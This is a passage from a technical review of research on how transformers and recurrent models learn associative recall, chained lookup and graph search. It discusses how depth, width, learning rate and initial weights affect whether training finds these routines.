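Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) found a similar barrier for chained lookup, and a way to overcome it, in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. Their chains alternate between facts in the prompt and facts the network must store in its weights. For example, a prompt might contain the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the network must combine these with the stored fact that a quarterback plays football.

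In the formal task, each fact table is a permutation of N items, and the answer is

σₖ(πₖ(… σ₁(π₁(x)) …))

The prompt gives x and the tables σ₁, …, σₖ, which are random for each example. The tables π₁, …, πₖ are the same throughout training but never appear in the prompt. If k is a power of two, log₂ k + 1 attention layers with one head each can represent the task exactly. Each layer doubles the length of the chain, as in the construction of Sanford and colleagues.

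Learning the hidden tables from complete chains is much harder. Suppose a network has the right entry for a fraction f of each hidden table, and let c = (Nf − 1)/(N − 1), which is 0 for a chance-level table and 1 for a perfect one. Because the tables in the prompt are random, errors at different steps combine independently, and the network's accuracy exceeds chance by

(1 − 1/N) cᵏ

This is again the product of strengths, now with k factors. With N = 5 and two of the five entries right in each table, c is 0.25. Accuracy exceeds chance by 20 percentage points for k = 1, by 0.3 points for k = 4, and by about 0.00000002 points for k = 16, which is too small to detect with any realistic number of examples.

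Wang and colleagues' lower bound covers any method that learns only from averages over the data, each known to within some error. Such a method needs either a number of averages or a precision that grows exponentially with k. An average over n examples typically has an error of about 1/√n, so exponentially high precision requires exponentially many examples. In principle, a number of examples roughly proportional to Nk contains enough information to identify the tables. The bound is a good guide to gradient descent, which uses averaged gradients, but it isn't proved for every way of running gradient descent.

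Their remedy is to include shorter chains. The network first trains on single steps, where even a partly correct table improves accuracy. It then trains on chains of length 2, 4 and so on up to k, and at each stage one more layer learns to join two chains that the previous layer can already follow. They proved that the number of examples needed then grows only as k⁴N⁶, apart from logarithmic factors. For k = 16 and N = 5, k⁴N⁶ is still about a billion, although the constants in such proofs are rarely tight.

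Training on all these lengths at once has the same guarantee. An untrained layer gives the next layer a uniform average with no information about the chain, so later layers have no gradient until it learns. The layers therefore learn in order, and the mixture acts as a curriculum without an explicit schedule.

They also trained a standard transformer encoder, with feed-forward networks and learned embeddings, on chains of length 4. It failed when the training data contained only chains of length 4 and succeeded when the data also included lengths 1 and 2. Since only the data changed, the model in the first run had enough capacity to solve the task, but training did not find the solution.

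### Learning to search one step at a time

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that transformers can learn a task that looks harder than following a chain. The network must find a path through a directed graph by depth-first search. At each step, it moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise goes back to the node it came from. It writes out every node it visits, so it can consult its earlier moves.

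Their two-layer network resembles an induction circuit. The prompt lists each edge as a source followed by a target, and the first layer copies the source to the target's position. In the second layer, one head finds edges whose source is the current node and scores their targets as possible next steps, while subtracting nodes already visited. A second head gives going back a lower score, so the network goes back only when the current node has no unvisited neighbour. For a graph with N nodes, one layer would need heads × width × precision to grow as N², whereas two layers need only about N log N.

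The training data consist of one small graph, relabelled in every possible way, with a record of the correct moves. As training continues, the loss falls toward zero on every directed graph with N nodes, including graphs unlike the training one. At worst it falls as t^(−(N−1)/N), which is nearly 1/t for large N. In an experiment with 16 nodes and 300 random test graphs, most kinds of move were correct from a training time of about 40, but moves from nodes with an edge back to their own predecessor took until about 20,000.

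The paper calls its data a curriculum, although the data don't progress from easy to hard. Instead, as in Muşat and colleagues' proof, the symmetry of the relabelled graphs keeps training within a small subspace, here described by eight numbers.

This result is compatible with the globality barrier. Abbe and colleagues' cycle task requires the answer at once, whereas Ma and Sojoudi's network is trained on every move. Each move depends on the current node, its edges and the nodes already visited, so even a few tokens carry information about it. The network also doesn't have to learn to copy sources to targets, because the first layer is fixed. Fixing that layer is like starting the toy loss at a = 1, which removes the plateau.

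### What the proofs of successful learning assume

Each proof that training succeeds removes part of the original difficulty.

| Proof | What can change during training | Starting weights | Type of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Three matrices, one step each, in a set order | Frozen parts random, matching weights near zero | Two softmax attention layers |
| Muşat and colleagues, on timing | Three numbers | All zero | Two softmax attention layers and a linear output |
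| Wang and colleagues | Matching weights and readouts, in a few large steps | Matching weights zero, readouts aligned with the construction | log₂ k + 1 softmax attention layers |
| Ma and Sojoudi | Matching weights of the second layer | Small values in a prescribed pattern | Two layers, with linear attention in the second |

Wang and colleagues fix the value matrices so that each layer already writes its result where the next layer reads it. A network that had to learn this as well would have more strengths to coordinate. Ma and Sojoudi's proof works only if certain weights start slightly larger than others. If all start equal, the head for going back may never become active, depending on how the software defines the gradient at a point where it is ambiguous.

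The lower bounds require fewer assumptions of this kind. Abbe and colleagues' theorem applies when all the weights are trained from a random start, and Wang and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on the architecture.

Some experiments go beyond the proofs. Bietti and colleagues' standard transformer, which included feed-forward networks, learned the circuit, and Muşat and colleagues found the same three components in a two-layer attention-only model with ordinary learned embeddings. Normal training can therefore probably find the circuit in small networks. The N² formula for how long the circuit takes to form has much narrower support, since the proof allows only three numbers to change and starts them all at zero.

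## Experiments that vary depth and width

Unlike the proofs, an experiment can train every weight of a network at several depths and widths. But a failure that seems to come from the network's size may come from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) varied depth, width and learning rate across more than 3,000 training runs, comparing transformers with recurrent models such as Mamba.

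### Recall with many queries

The main task was multi-query associative recall, or MQAR. The input alternates keys and values, then repeats some of the keys, and the network must give the value paired with each repeated key. After A 6 I 9 C 7, the correct answers to the queries C and A are 7 and 6. The pairings are new in every sequence, so storing them in the weights doesn't help.

Some language models replace attention with gated convolutions. A convolution mixes each token's vector with the vectors at set distances from it, using the same learned weights for every input, and gating multiplies the result by another function of the input. These models had solved the older recall tests perfectly, yet they predicted real text less well than transformers did. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MQAR to explain this discrepancy.

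On average, 82% of the difference came from the 6.4% of tokens that completed a pair already seen in the same text and not very common in the training data. On those tokens, a transformer with 125 million parameters had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 2.16, compared with 5.00 for Hyena, a gated-convolution model with 158 million. On all other tokens, Hyena had a slightly lower perplexity than the transformer, 12.28 compared with 12.45.

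The older tests had one query per input, always in the same place, and fewer than 50 different tokens. MQAR has several queries at varying positions and a vocabulary of thousands. Arora and colleagues proved that a broad class of gated-convolution models must be wider for longer inputs to solve MQAR, while the width attention needs does not depend on input length.

Okpekpe and Orvieto used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and four problem sizes, from sequences of 64 tokens with 4 pairs to sequences of 512 tokens with 64 pairs. They trained one-layer and two-layer models at widths from 64 to 2,048, with a feed-forward network in each layer. For every combination, they tried a range of learning rates with three random seeds and reported the accuracy at the best rate.

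Two-layer attention solved every problem size, even at width 64. Adding more layers brought no further improvement.

### The learning rate as a confounder

The two-layer transformer did well over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena had accuracy near zero at most rates and near 100% at a few. Arora and colleagues had tested widely spaced rates, which could miss these narrow ranges.

A coarse learning-rate search had made Mamba look incapable of recall over long sequences. With a finer search, two-layer Mamba solved MQAR at widths far below the sequence length. Only the learning rate had changed, so the earlier failure came from training rather than from a limit of Mamba's fixed-size state.

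Hyena also improved, but at small widths it still did much worse than attention. With one layer and 256 tokens, Hyena needed a width of 1,024, but Mamba needed only 64. This fits the proof in *Zoology*, which applies to models whose convolution weights are the same for every input, whereas Mamba's updates depend on the input. So Okpekpe and Orvieto overstate their case when they write that transformers differ from state-space models mainly in optimization, not expressive power. Their evidence supports this for Mamba on MQAR, but less well for Hyena.

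Mamba may be hard to train because its memory decays. Suppose a recurrent model keeps a fraction a of its state at each step. After 256 steps, a token's contribution has shrunk to a²⁵⁶, which is about 0.08 for a = 0.99, 0.006 for a = 0.98 and two trillionths for a = 0.9. A small change to a weight can therefore make a distant token's contribution and its gradient vanish. DeltaNet, a newer recurrent model whose updates don't force this decay, was about as robust to the learning rate as a transformer. DeltaNet and Mamba also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. The starting weights also affect whether a recurrent model learns to recall.

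*Memory by Design* (2026) compares two-block models on MQAR at widths of 64, 128 and 256, and uses one learning rate per model across all widths and seeds. If a model's best learning rate changes with its width, such a comparison can understate the model's performance at some widths.

### Widening and deepening a recurrent model

For their second task, copying a string, Okpekpe and Orvieto followed the set-up of Jelassi and colleagues. Mamba again succeeded only within a narrow range of learning rates, and its success also depended on how they added parameters.

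| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Matching the transformer's parameter count by doubling Mamba's depth therefore makes Mamba look unable to copy. Okpekpe and Orvieto attribute the advantage of width to a larger state, which lets the model compress the past less. But if each layer's state is proportional to its width, the deeper model has about 45% more state in total (24 layers × 1,024 versus 12 layers × 1,408).

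Raw storage is probably not the limit in any of these models. Even if a layer of width 1,024 stored only one 32-bit number per unit of width, it could hold about 7,000 random letters. Jelassi and colleagues' counting argument would rule out the narrow models only for longer strings. The narrow models might still be unable to search what they store, or training might not have found a way to do it. We can't distinguish these explanations from the table, since width affects both.

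### One layer of attention

One-layer attention failed on MQAR at every width up to 2,048, and its accuracy didn't rise with width. It didn't fit the training data either, so memorizing the training sequences doesn't explain the failure.

Okpekpe and Orvieto describe the layer's accuracy both as random guessing and as about one recalled pair per sequence. These descriptions agree if the network guesses among the values in the context. With 64 pairs, such a guess is right for one pair in 64, or 1.6% of the time. A guess from the whole vocabulary would be right about 0.01% of the time. So the layer seems to have learned which tokens are possible answers, but not which value belongs to which key. An average over the context contains this much information, as it did early in the training of Bietti and colleagues' networks.

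Adding a short convolution to the layer was enough to fix the problem.

| One-layer model | Accuracy on MQAR |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention, convolution on queries only | 2% |
| Attention, convolution on keys only | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on values only | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on queries, keys and values | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without its convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without its gating | 98% |
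| Mamba's recurrent core with a feed-forward network | 98% |

The convolution on keys replaces a previous-token head. In the sequence C 7 … C, it mixes C into the key at the position of 7. The later C can then match that key and retrieve 7, so one attention layer completes the induction routine. A convolution on queries can't do this because it leaves the key at the position of 7 unchanged.

A convolution on values can work differently. The later C matches the earlier C, whose value must already include the 7 that follows it, so the convolution must look forward as well as back. If it looked only back, the network must have used a less direct routine.

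Mamba hardly needed its own convolution. Its recurrent core reads tokens in order and can combine a value with the key just before it.

During training, the loss of one-layer attention had a sudden bump, with no gain in accuracy. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that training was pushing the layer toward forming induction heads, but that the layer lacked the expressivity to use them. The bump is weak evidence for this, because one-layer Mamba had a similar bump and went on to solve the task, and Lavie and colleagues showed that a single attention head can change abruptly without a second layer.

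### Does theory explain the one-layer failure?

Okpekpe and Orvieto also suggest that one layer has too little memory, citing Sanford and colleagues' lower bound on heads × width × precision for one-layer transformers. But that bound is far too weak to exclude a solution here. At width 2,048, with 16-bit numbers, the heads can deliver 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits to a position, however many heads share the width. The proof excludes a solution only if this number is less than the input length n, but with n = 256 it is 128 times n. The 16 key-value pairs contain only 416 bits, at 13 bits per token. If memory were the limit, we would also expect a 32-fold increase in width to help at least a little.

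We can show that a solution exists for 16 pairs by constructing one; an asymptotic bound that permits a solution doesn't show this. Suppose the pairs always fill the first 32 positions and the layer has 32 heads of dimension 64. Each head attends to one fixed position and copies the token there into its own part of the residual stream. The heads write keys as whole numbers and values as 13-bit binary codes.

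The feed-forward network must now output a bit b of a value if its key k equals the query q, and 0 otherwise. It can do this by computing

k − q + b/2

which equals ½ only if k = q and b = 1. A function that is 1 at ½ and 0 at every other multiple of ½ therefore gives the right answer. Three ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, can produce this function. With 16 pairs of 13 bits each, the network needs 624 units.

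If we leave out layer normalization, a one-layer transformer of width 2,048 with 32 heads can thus represent the task. This solution relies on the pairs being in fixed places, so it is not general lookup. It also doesn't work with a single head, which returns only one weighted sum. The expressivity explanation could still be right for a layer with few heads.

If a 32-head layer also failed after ordinary training, that would be a failure of learning. A second run started near the constructed weights would then test whether gradient descent can at least keep the solution. Showing whether a layer with few heads fails because of its architecture or its training would take another construction, or a lower bound that also accounts for the size of the feed-forward network. Success with a convolution doesn't answer that question, because a convolution changes the architecture.

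### Larger models and graph search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied a task that needs many lookups. The input lists the edges of a directed graph without cycles, then a start vertex and a goal vertex. The network must output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. For example, if the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6, the answer is 3.

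A model could solve many random graphs of this kind with a shortcut, because the goal is usually only one or two steps away. Saparov and colleagues therefore generated graphs in which the required number of steps varied evenly and simple heuristics didn't help. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million such examples, with up to 41 vertices, was at least 96% accurate at every distance up to 20 steps.

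To learn how the network did this, they changed individual attention weights and patched the inputs, which showed which attention operations affected the answer and what information each used. For each vertex, the network stored a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. The sets can double in reach at every layer, as pointers do in the doubling construction of Sanford and colleagues. This account explained 92% to 99% of the test examples, compared with at most 5% for an untrained network. The trained network didn't always merge the largest sets available, probably because it had more layers than it needed.

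Training can therefore find a logarithmic-depth routine, but it did so less reliably as the graphs grew. With eight layers and 14 random seeds for each graph size, the share of runs that learned the task after 236 million examples fell towards zero as the maximum size rose to 50 vertices. At the sizes where only some seeds succeeded, suitable weights existed for that architecture, but training did not find them in the other runs. This is better evidence of a learning failure than one-layer attention provides, because the successful runs used the same architecture and the same kind of data as the failed ones.

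Larger models did not remove the difficulty. Saparov and colleagues compared models with 0.9 to 60.4 million parameters on graphs of up to 31 vertices, using four seeds for each model size. The larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to solve the task. The difficulty of learning Abbe and colleagues' cycle task had also risen steeply as the task grew.

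These results don't rule out a benefit from scale. Saparov and colleagues made the models larger by widening them, so the comparison doesn't test depth. They also used a learning rate of 0.00001 in all their experiments. The best rate may well depend on width here, as it did for Okpekpe and Orvieto, although the optimizer and architecture differ, and using a single rate could hide a benefit of size. Saparov and colleagues predict that future transformers won't solve search with standard training, but that goes well beyond models of 60 million parameters, and they acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently.

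Letting the network search one step at a time reduced the depth it needed. A three-layer network could learn depth-first search at every graph size Saparov and colleagues tried, but learning became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more total computation. Ma and Sojoudi's proof that transformers learn depth-first search fixes the first layer in advance, whereas these networks had to learn every layer, so the two results are compatible.

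### Dividing the width among heads

The heads in a layer usually split its width, so adding heads makes each one narrower. Yu, Jiang and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Performance–Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025), starting with a single layer that had to add up the vectors of the previous four tokens.

The theory uses heads whose attention depends only on position, not content. Each head's attention falls off exponentially with distance, and a weighted sum of several such curves can approximate a spike at one distance. For the token m places back, the approximation error with H heads is at most about 1.3e^(0.02m)/H. More heads reduce this error, but at a fixed total width they must be narrower, and a head narrower than the token vector loses part of the token. For token vectors of length 8 and a total width of 256, the best compromise is eight heads of dimension 8 for each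 of the four distances, or 32 heads in all. This division also gave the lowest error in experiments with several learning rates and seeds.

Eight heads per distance is not a minimum. The recipe by Yang and colleagues for fetching from a given position needs only one head because it can use position numbers. The theory minimizes an upper bound on the error of one construction, so its agreement with training is informative but doesn't show that training found that construction.

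Yu and colleagues also trained two-layer networks of width 256 on an induction task, with 1 to 32 heads, and report that the number of heads influenced how well the networks learned it. They tried three learning rates and three seeds and selected the best model. This makes a badly chosen learning rate a less likely explanation for the effect, but it also hides how often training fails. They advise starting with few heads and trying a small range around that number, since very narrow heads can do badly even on simple tasks.

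A second theorem in the paper suggests that making heads wider brings diminishing returns on long inputs. If every score lies between −Δ and Δ, the theorem bounds how much the attention weights respond to a small change in the scores by 2e^(2Δ)/n. This bound is useful for heads that spread their attention widely, but not for sharp lookup. In a near-exact lookup among 1,000 entries, the best score has to lead the others by about 11.5, so Δ is at least 5.75 and the bound is at least about 198, while the true response can never exceed ½. The theorem therefore doesn't show that sharp lookup heads can be narrow.

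### Fetching a bit from an address

Alex Towell's *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* (2026) uses a small teaching example to examine both depth and how to recognize a lookup. A transformer reads a string of memory bits followed by a binary address, and must output the bit stored there. The post is part of *Inductive Biases in Neural Networks*, an informal series that has not been peer reviewed. Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) had proposed a similar benchmark, Pointer Value Retrieval, in which one part of the input specifies where to look in another part.

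According to Towell, one layer is not enough because the query at the last position depends only on the last token, which is one bit of the address. With two layers, the first can gather the whole address and the second can fetch the bit stored there. This worked for small memories, but at a certain memory size a two-layer model stayed barely above chance, and neither more width nor longer training helped. A three-layer model with the same width and training budget solved the task.

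In principle, two layers can build the query for a memory of any size if their numbers are precise enough, contrary to Towell's explanation that a larger memory needs a more fully assembled query than two layers can build. A first-layer head can give the three bits of an address weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. For the address 101, it returns 5/7, from which the second layer can recover the cell number, 5. A second-layer head can then use 5 as the wanted position in Yang and colleagues' recipe. The third layer therefore probably made a solution easier to find rather than making one possible. This reading is tentative because the post doesn't report memory sizes, the number of runs or a search over learning rates.

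In a companion post, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, Towell found that the three-layer model read the addressed cell in nearly all the cases he tested. When he flipped the bit in that cell, the output followed the new value about 99.5% of the time. Flipping a bit in any other cell changed the output only about 0.5% of the time.

The attention maps mostly did not show the lookup. One head in the small model put nearly all its weight on the addressed cell, but in the larger model, the final position barely concentrated on the right cell for most addresses. Attention weights can hide a lookup when the value vectors differ in length. A weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 20 contributes 1, while a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes only 0.09. Information can also pass through several positions before it reaches the output.

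Saparov and colleagues found that in some layers of their graph-search models, a token attended strongly to every other token except one, yet the information it received came from the token it left out. This can work because leaving one item out of an average changes the average in a way that identifies the missing item.

To trace the route in his own model, Towell ran it once on the original input and once with the addressed bit flipped. He then patched the residual stream from the first run into the second, one layer and position at a time, to see which patches restored the original answer. The bit's value moved from the addressed cell towards the output position over several layers. His tests contradicted his first guess, that one layer refined a lookup begun by the earlier ones, and his second, that different heads handled different addresses.

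## Experiments that vary initialization

In Saparov and colleagues' graph-search experiments, some runs learned the task and others didn't, although only the random seed differed. A seed determines a network's starting weights and usually also the order of its training examples. The starting weights may decide which of several equally good circuits forms, or whether the network learns the routine at all. These are separate experimental questions, because a network that forms any of the good circuits has learned the task.

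### Three induction circuits in one network

The two heads of an induction circuit only have to be in different layers, so a network with three layers and one head per layer could form any of three such circuits. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied which one forms. The task was associative recall with four pairs of tokens in each input. The tokens' vectors kept changing during training, so memorizing pairs didn't help.

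Seven numbers describe the three circuits.

| Layers used | Attention to the previous token | Matching | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | α | β | γ |
| 1 and 3 | α | β′ | γ′ |
| 2 and 3 | α′ | β″ | γ′ |

The strengths of these three steps are α, β and γ, as in the same group's 2025 proof about timing. The primed numbers are their counterparts in other layers.

The circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the circuit in layers 1 and 3 can reinforce each other, because both require α. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with the first because it requires the layer-2 head to attend to the previous token instead of matching. It conflicts with the second because it requires the layer-3 head to match against copies made by layer 2 instead of layer 1.

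### The invariant manifold

An invariant manifold justifies using seven numbers to describe the training of this network's roughly 200,000 weights. It is a set of weight settings that training never leaves if it starts there. The 2025 proof used such a set for one task and two layers. The new theorem covers any number of layers and heads, and a class of tasks that includes associative recall, k-hop lookup and matching on longer prefixes.

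The proof again relies on symmetry, which keeps the average gradient from favouring a particular token or position. The attention weights of a first-layer head can therefore learn only to attend to the same token, to a token's fixed partner (if the data contain pairs worth memorizing), to the same position, or to the previous position.

In the second layer, the query and the key can each use either the original token or what the first layer copied, which gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 possibilities, and the output has 8. A two-layer network with one head per layer therefore has a 28-dimensional manifold, and the same counting gives 100 dimensions for three layers. The theorem assumes that each step uses the average gradient, that token vectors are perpendicular, and that the value and output matrices stay fixed and write into separate directions.

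Musat and colleagues prove that training stays on the manifold if it starts there, but not that it moves toward the manifold from elsewhere. Their theorem allows small deviations from the manifold to either grow or shrink during training. This matters because ordinary random weights start off the manifold.

The evidence that training moves the weights toward the manifold is empirical. In a two-layer network, the weights became more aligned with the manifold during training, and only four of the 28 numbers grew much. Three were the α, β and γ of the induction circuit, and the fourth stored memorized pairs. Keeping only α, β and γ lowered accuracy from 77% to 75% on pairs that had to be read from the context, while keeping any two of the three lowered it to 5% or less.

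A five-layer network trained on two-hop lookup was 93.8% accurate, and its accuracy rose to 95.3% when the researchers removed every part of its weights that lay off the manifold. These results support the idea that training moves the weights toward the manifold in a simplified architecture, but they come from a handful of runs.

### Which circuit wins

To map the competition, Musat and colleagues started β and β″ at random values between 0 and 0.6 and everything else at zero. After every training step, they removed any part of the weights outside the seven directions. They repeated this for several thousand seeds and coloured each pair of starting values by the winning circuit, which was the one that gave the lowest loss when kept alone.

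The initial strength of a circuit's own parts only partly predicts whether it wins. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tends to win when β″, which it uses, starts out large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefits from a large β, which it doesn't use, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need a large β″ as well as a large β.

The toy loss from the theory of plateaus suggests a reason for the first surprise. If a circuit's strength is roughly the product of its three numbers, the gradient for α is proportional to βγ + β′γ′. A large β therefore makes α grow early, and the circuit in layers 1 and 3 can then use α. For the second surprise, the paper proposes that a large β″ stimulates the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, so the circuit in layers 1 and 2 wins. Training curves from 12 seeds appear to fit this account.

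The circuit in layers 2 and 3 has sharp boundaries with the other two, so near a boundary a tiny change in one starting value changes which circuit forms. The boundary between those two, which share α, is blurred.

This is good evidence that starting weights can determine which of several equivalent circuits a model learns, but it isn't evidence of a learning failure. Under the three-part test, the routine is representable, but the results don't show that ordinary training fails to find it. The method also labels one circuit the winner in every run, even when two circuits perform the task together or none works well.

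The map describes a network with seven adjustable numbers, whereas an ordinary network starts with small random values in every direction. Two five-layer networks trained without this restriction learned different circuits for two-hop lookup. One relied mainly on layers 1, 3 and 4, and the other on layers 1, 2 and 3. That fits the idea of competing circuits, but it doesn't show that the starting weights caused the difference.

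### What random weights can already do

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested whether an ordinary network's random matrices already contain something useful. They froze all the attention and feed-forward weights of two-layer transformers at their random starting values and trained only the token vectors, the position vectors and the output table that turns the final vector into a prediction.

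One of their tasks was associative recall, with up to 30 markers in each input, each followed by its value. These are median accuracies over ten random starts.

| Width | Only embeddings and output table trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 7.5% | 12.0% |

At width 1,024, the frozen network's attention looked like an induction circuit. In the first layer, values attended to their markers, and in the second layer, the query attended to the correct value.

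Zhong and Andreas call their explanation subspace selection. For most choices of token vectors, a random W_QK doesn't match tokens usefully. But training can place the token vectors in the few directions where the matrix happens to do what the task needs, and it has many more directions to choose from in a space of 1,024 dimensions than in one of 16.

So the random network can perform lookup when given the right encoding, but this doesn't show that it already performs lookup. Training only the output table and leaving the input vectors random gave 17.7% accuracy. Training only the input vectors gave 100.0%, and training everything except the position vectors gave 98.5%.

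Storing arbitrary facts was much harder for a frozen network. A network of width 128 memorized 80.5% of 262,144 random associations when all its weights were trained, but only 4.5% when its inner layers were frozen. The frozen network also stored less per trainable parameter, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88. The general routine for looking things up in the context therefore seems much easier to find among random weights than a particular set of facts.

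The result at width 1,024 passes the first part of the test because it shows that suitable weights exist, but there is no failure to explain at that width. Training does fail at width 16, for unclear reasons. Guessing among the values in the context would score about 3% with 30 pairs and more with fewer, so neither narrow network shows much sign of lookup. Strobl and colleagues' two-layer construction needs a width of only 7, which suggests that 16 could be enough, but it relies on hard attention. Without a working softmax network of width 16, we can't tell whether full training missed a solution or no solution exists.

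### A start that leads to the wrong minimum

In *Local to Global*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) describe a case where the starting weights determine whether training succeeds or fails permanently. They trained a one-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. After a 0, the next symbol is 1 with probability p, and after a 1, it is 0 with probability q. Both p and q are fixed, so the network can store them in its weights and needs only the current symbol to predict the next one. This makes the task simpler than lookup, so it can be analyzed exactly.

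In trained networks, each weight matrix came close to having rank one. This let them reduce the network to two numbers, e for the strength of the embedding and w for the strength of the feed-forward layer. The logit for predicting 1 is then higher after a 1 than after a 0 by

D = e²(1 + 2w|w|)

The best value of D is log[(1 − p)(1 − q)/(pq)]. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, this is log 0.25, or about −1.39. Since e² can't be negative, D is negative only if w is below −1/√2, or about −0.71. A network with small starting weights has w near 0, where D is positive, which is the wrong sign.

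Small weight changes can then improve the predictions only by shrinking e. At e = 0 the network ignores the current symbol and predicts from the overall frequency of 1s. Its loss is about 0.666, compared with the best possible 0.619. This is a local minimum, unlike the plateaus described earlier, so longer training with small steps doesn't escape it.

If p + q is less than 1, the best D is positive and the same small starting weights lead to the best solution. So whether a starting point is good depends on the data. It also depends on the architecture, because e is squared only when the network uses the same vector to read a symbol and to predict it. If it used separate vectors, their product could be negative.

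The proof covers the reduced network, trained in infinitely small steps. Makkuva and colleagues then trained the full one-layer transformer with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. When they started it from the usual small random weights, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the transformer ended at the loss of the frequency-only predictor. They then used the theory to help choose the starting weights, setting every entry of the embedding to 0.5 and the entries of the two feed-forward matrices to 1 and −1, and the transformer reached the best possible loss.

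This result meets all three parts of the test. They had proved that good weights exist for this architecture, training from the usual starting weights did not find them, and changing only the starting weights let training find them. It is a clear learning failure, though the routine does not retrieve anything from the context.

### The scale of the starting weights

The starting weights can also affect which of two rules a network learns when both fit its training data. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions by Reasoning or Memorizing*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave transformers sequences of nine tokens. Each sequence contained a number followed by two instructions, and the other tokens were distractions. The instructions 1, 2, 3 and 4 mean add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8, so the answer for 23 followed by 1 2 is 29.

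Of the 16 ordered pairs of instructions, 14 followed these rules in training. For the pair 3 4, the training data was deliberately inconsistent, subtracting 6 instead of 10. The pair 4 3 never appeared. For that pair, a network that applies the instructions one by one would subtract 10, and a network that ignores their order would subtract 6.

The researchers drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to a layer. With d = 400, a γ of 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.05, and a γ of 0.8 gives about 0.008. They varied γ and the number of layers, keeping one head per layer and a width of 400.

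Small starting weights favoured subtracting 10, and larger ones favoured subtracting 6. In some settings, models with larger starting weights were close to 100% accurate when subtracting 6 was counted as correct. Deep networks with still larger starting weights did badly even on pairs they had seen. Each result is an average over three seeds, using the best of nine learning rates for each seed. GPT-2 models showed the same trend over four runs.

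The two solutions move and combine information in different orders. In a two-layer network with small starting weights, the first layer carried the number to each instruction, and the second combined the results at the last position. With larger starting weights, the first layer merged the two instructions, and the second fetched the number. This account is less certain than the finding that the answers differ, because it is based on attention patterns and comparisons of internal vectors rather than on interventions in the network.

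Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with small starting weights has to build up its complexity, so it settles on the solution that needs the least. Learning four separate instructions requires less complexity than learning ten unordered pairs.

On the three-part test, the same architecture can represent both solutions, and the scale of the starting weights changes which one training finds. As the paper acknowledges, the inconsistent pair makes the intended rule ambiguous, so neither answer for 4 3 is strictly correct. The experiment is therefore better evidence of inductive bias than of a learning failure.

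This bias also depends on training settings. In a further experiment, the researchers withheld both 3 4 and 4 3 from a three-layer network with γ = 0.5. Higher learning rates and stronger weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, both led the network toward applying the instructions one by one. Their comparisons on more language-like tasks changed weight decay and starting scale together, so they can't isolate the effect of initialization.

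Small starting weights aren't always better, either. They lengthen the plateau in the toy loss, and they led Makkuva and colleagues' network to the wrong minimum.

### An attention-like start for Mamba

The largest effect on lookup itself comes from a recurrent model. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, asked whether Mamba copies and recalls poorly because its state is too small or because it is hard to train. In a Mamba layer, the weight that position i gives to an earlier position j is roughly

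(Cᵢ · Bⱼ) × (the fraction of the state that survives from j to i)

Here Cᵢ and Bⱼ are vectors computed from the two tokens, much like a query and a key. If none of the state decays, the layer computes attention without the softmax. But layers trained from Mamba's default initialization tended to use only recent tokens.

The researchers tried four changes to the starting weights:

- The state barely decays.
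- A parameter that scales each update, called the step size, starts near 1.
- The matrices that produce C and B start out similar, so that a token's C matches the B of a similar token.
- The convolution before the recurrent step passes each token through unchanged.

The experiments covered all 16 combinations with ten seeds each, using 24-layer models of width 1,024 trained to copy 50-token strings. The best starting weights differed between the two versions of Mamba. In the original, only the slower decay clearly helped, and the unchanged convolution was somewhat harmful. In Mamba 2, slower decay and similar matrices each helped, and adding the unchanged convolution brought accuracy to 100% in many cases.

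The new initialization also let Mamba 2 copy well with a smaller state. With the default initialization, it needed a large state to copy even 50 tokens perfectly, which looks like the storage limit that Jelassi and colleagues proved. With the new one, a state of 32 numbers per unit of width did about as well as 512 did with the default. At a width of 1,024, the smaller state still holds 32,768 numbers per layer, far more than 50 tokens should require.

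A two-layer Mamba 2 showed similar gains on longer inputs. When trained from the default initial weights, it struggled to copy strings of 1,000 tokens and failed at multi-query recall at a length of about 900. The new initial weights let it fit training data with strings of about 4,000 tokens and recall problems of at least 1,800. They also improved accuracy on inputs longer than those in training, often up to twice the length, but Mamba still didn't generalize to much longer ones.

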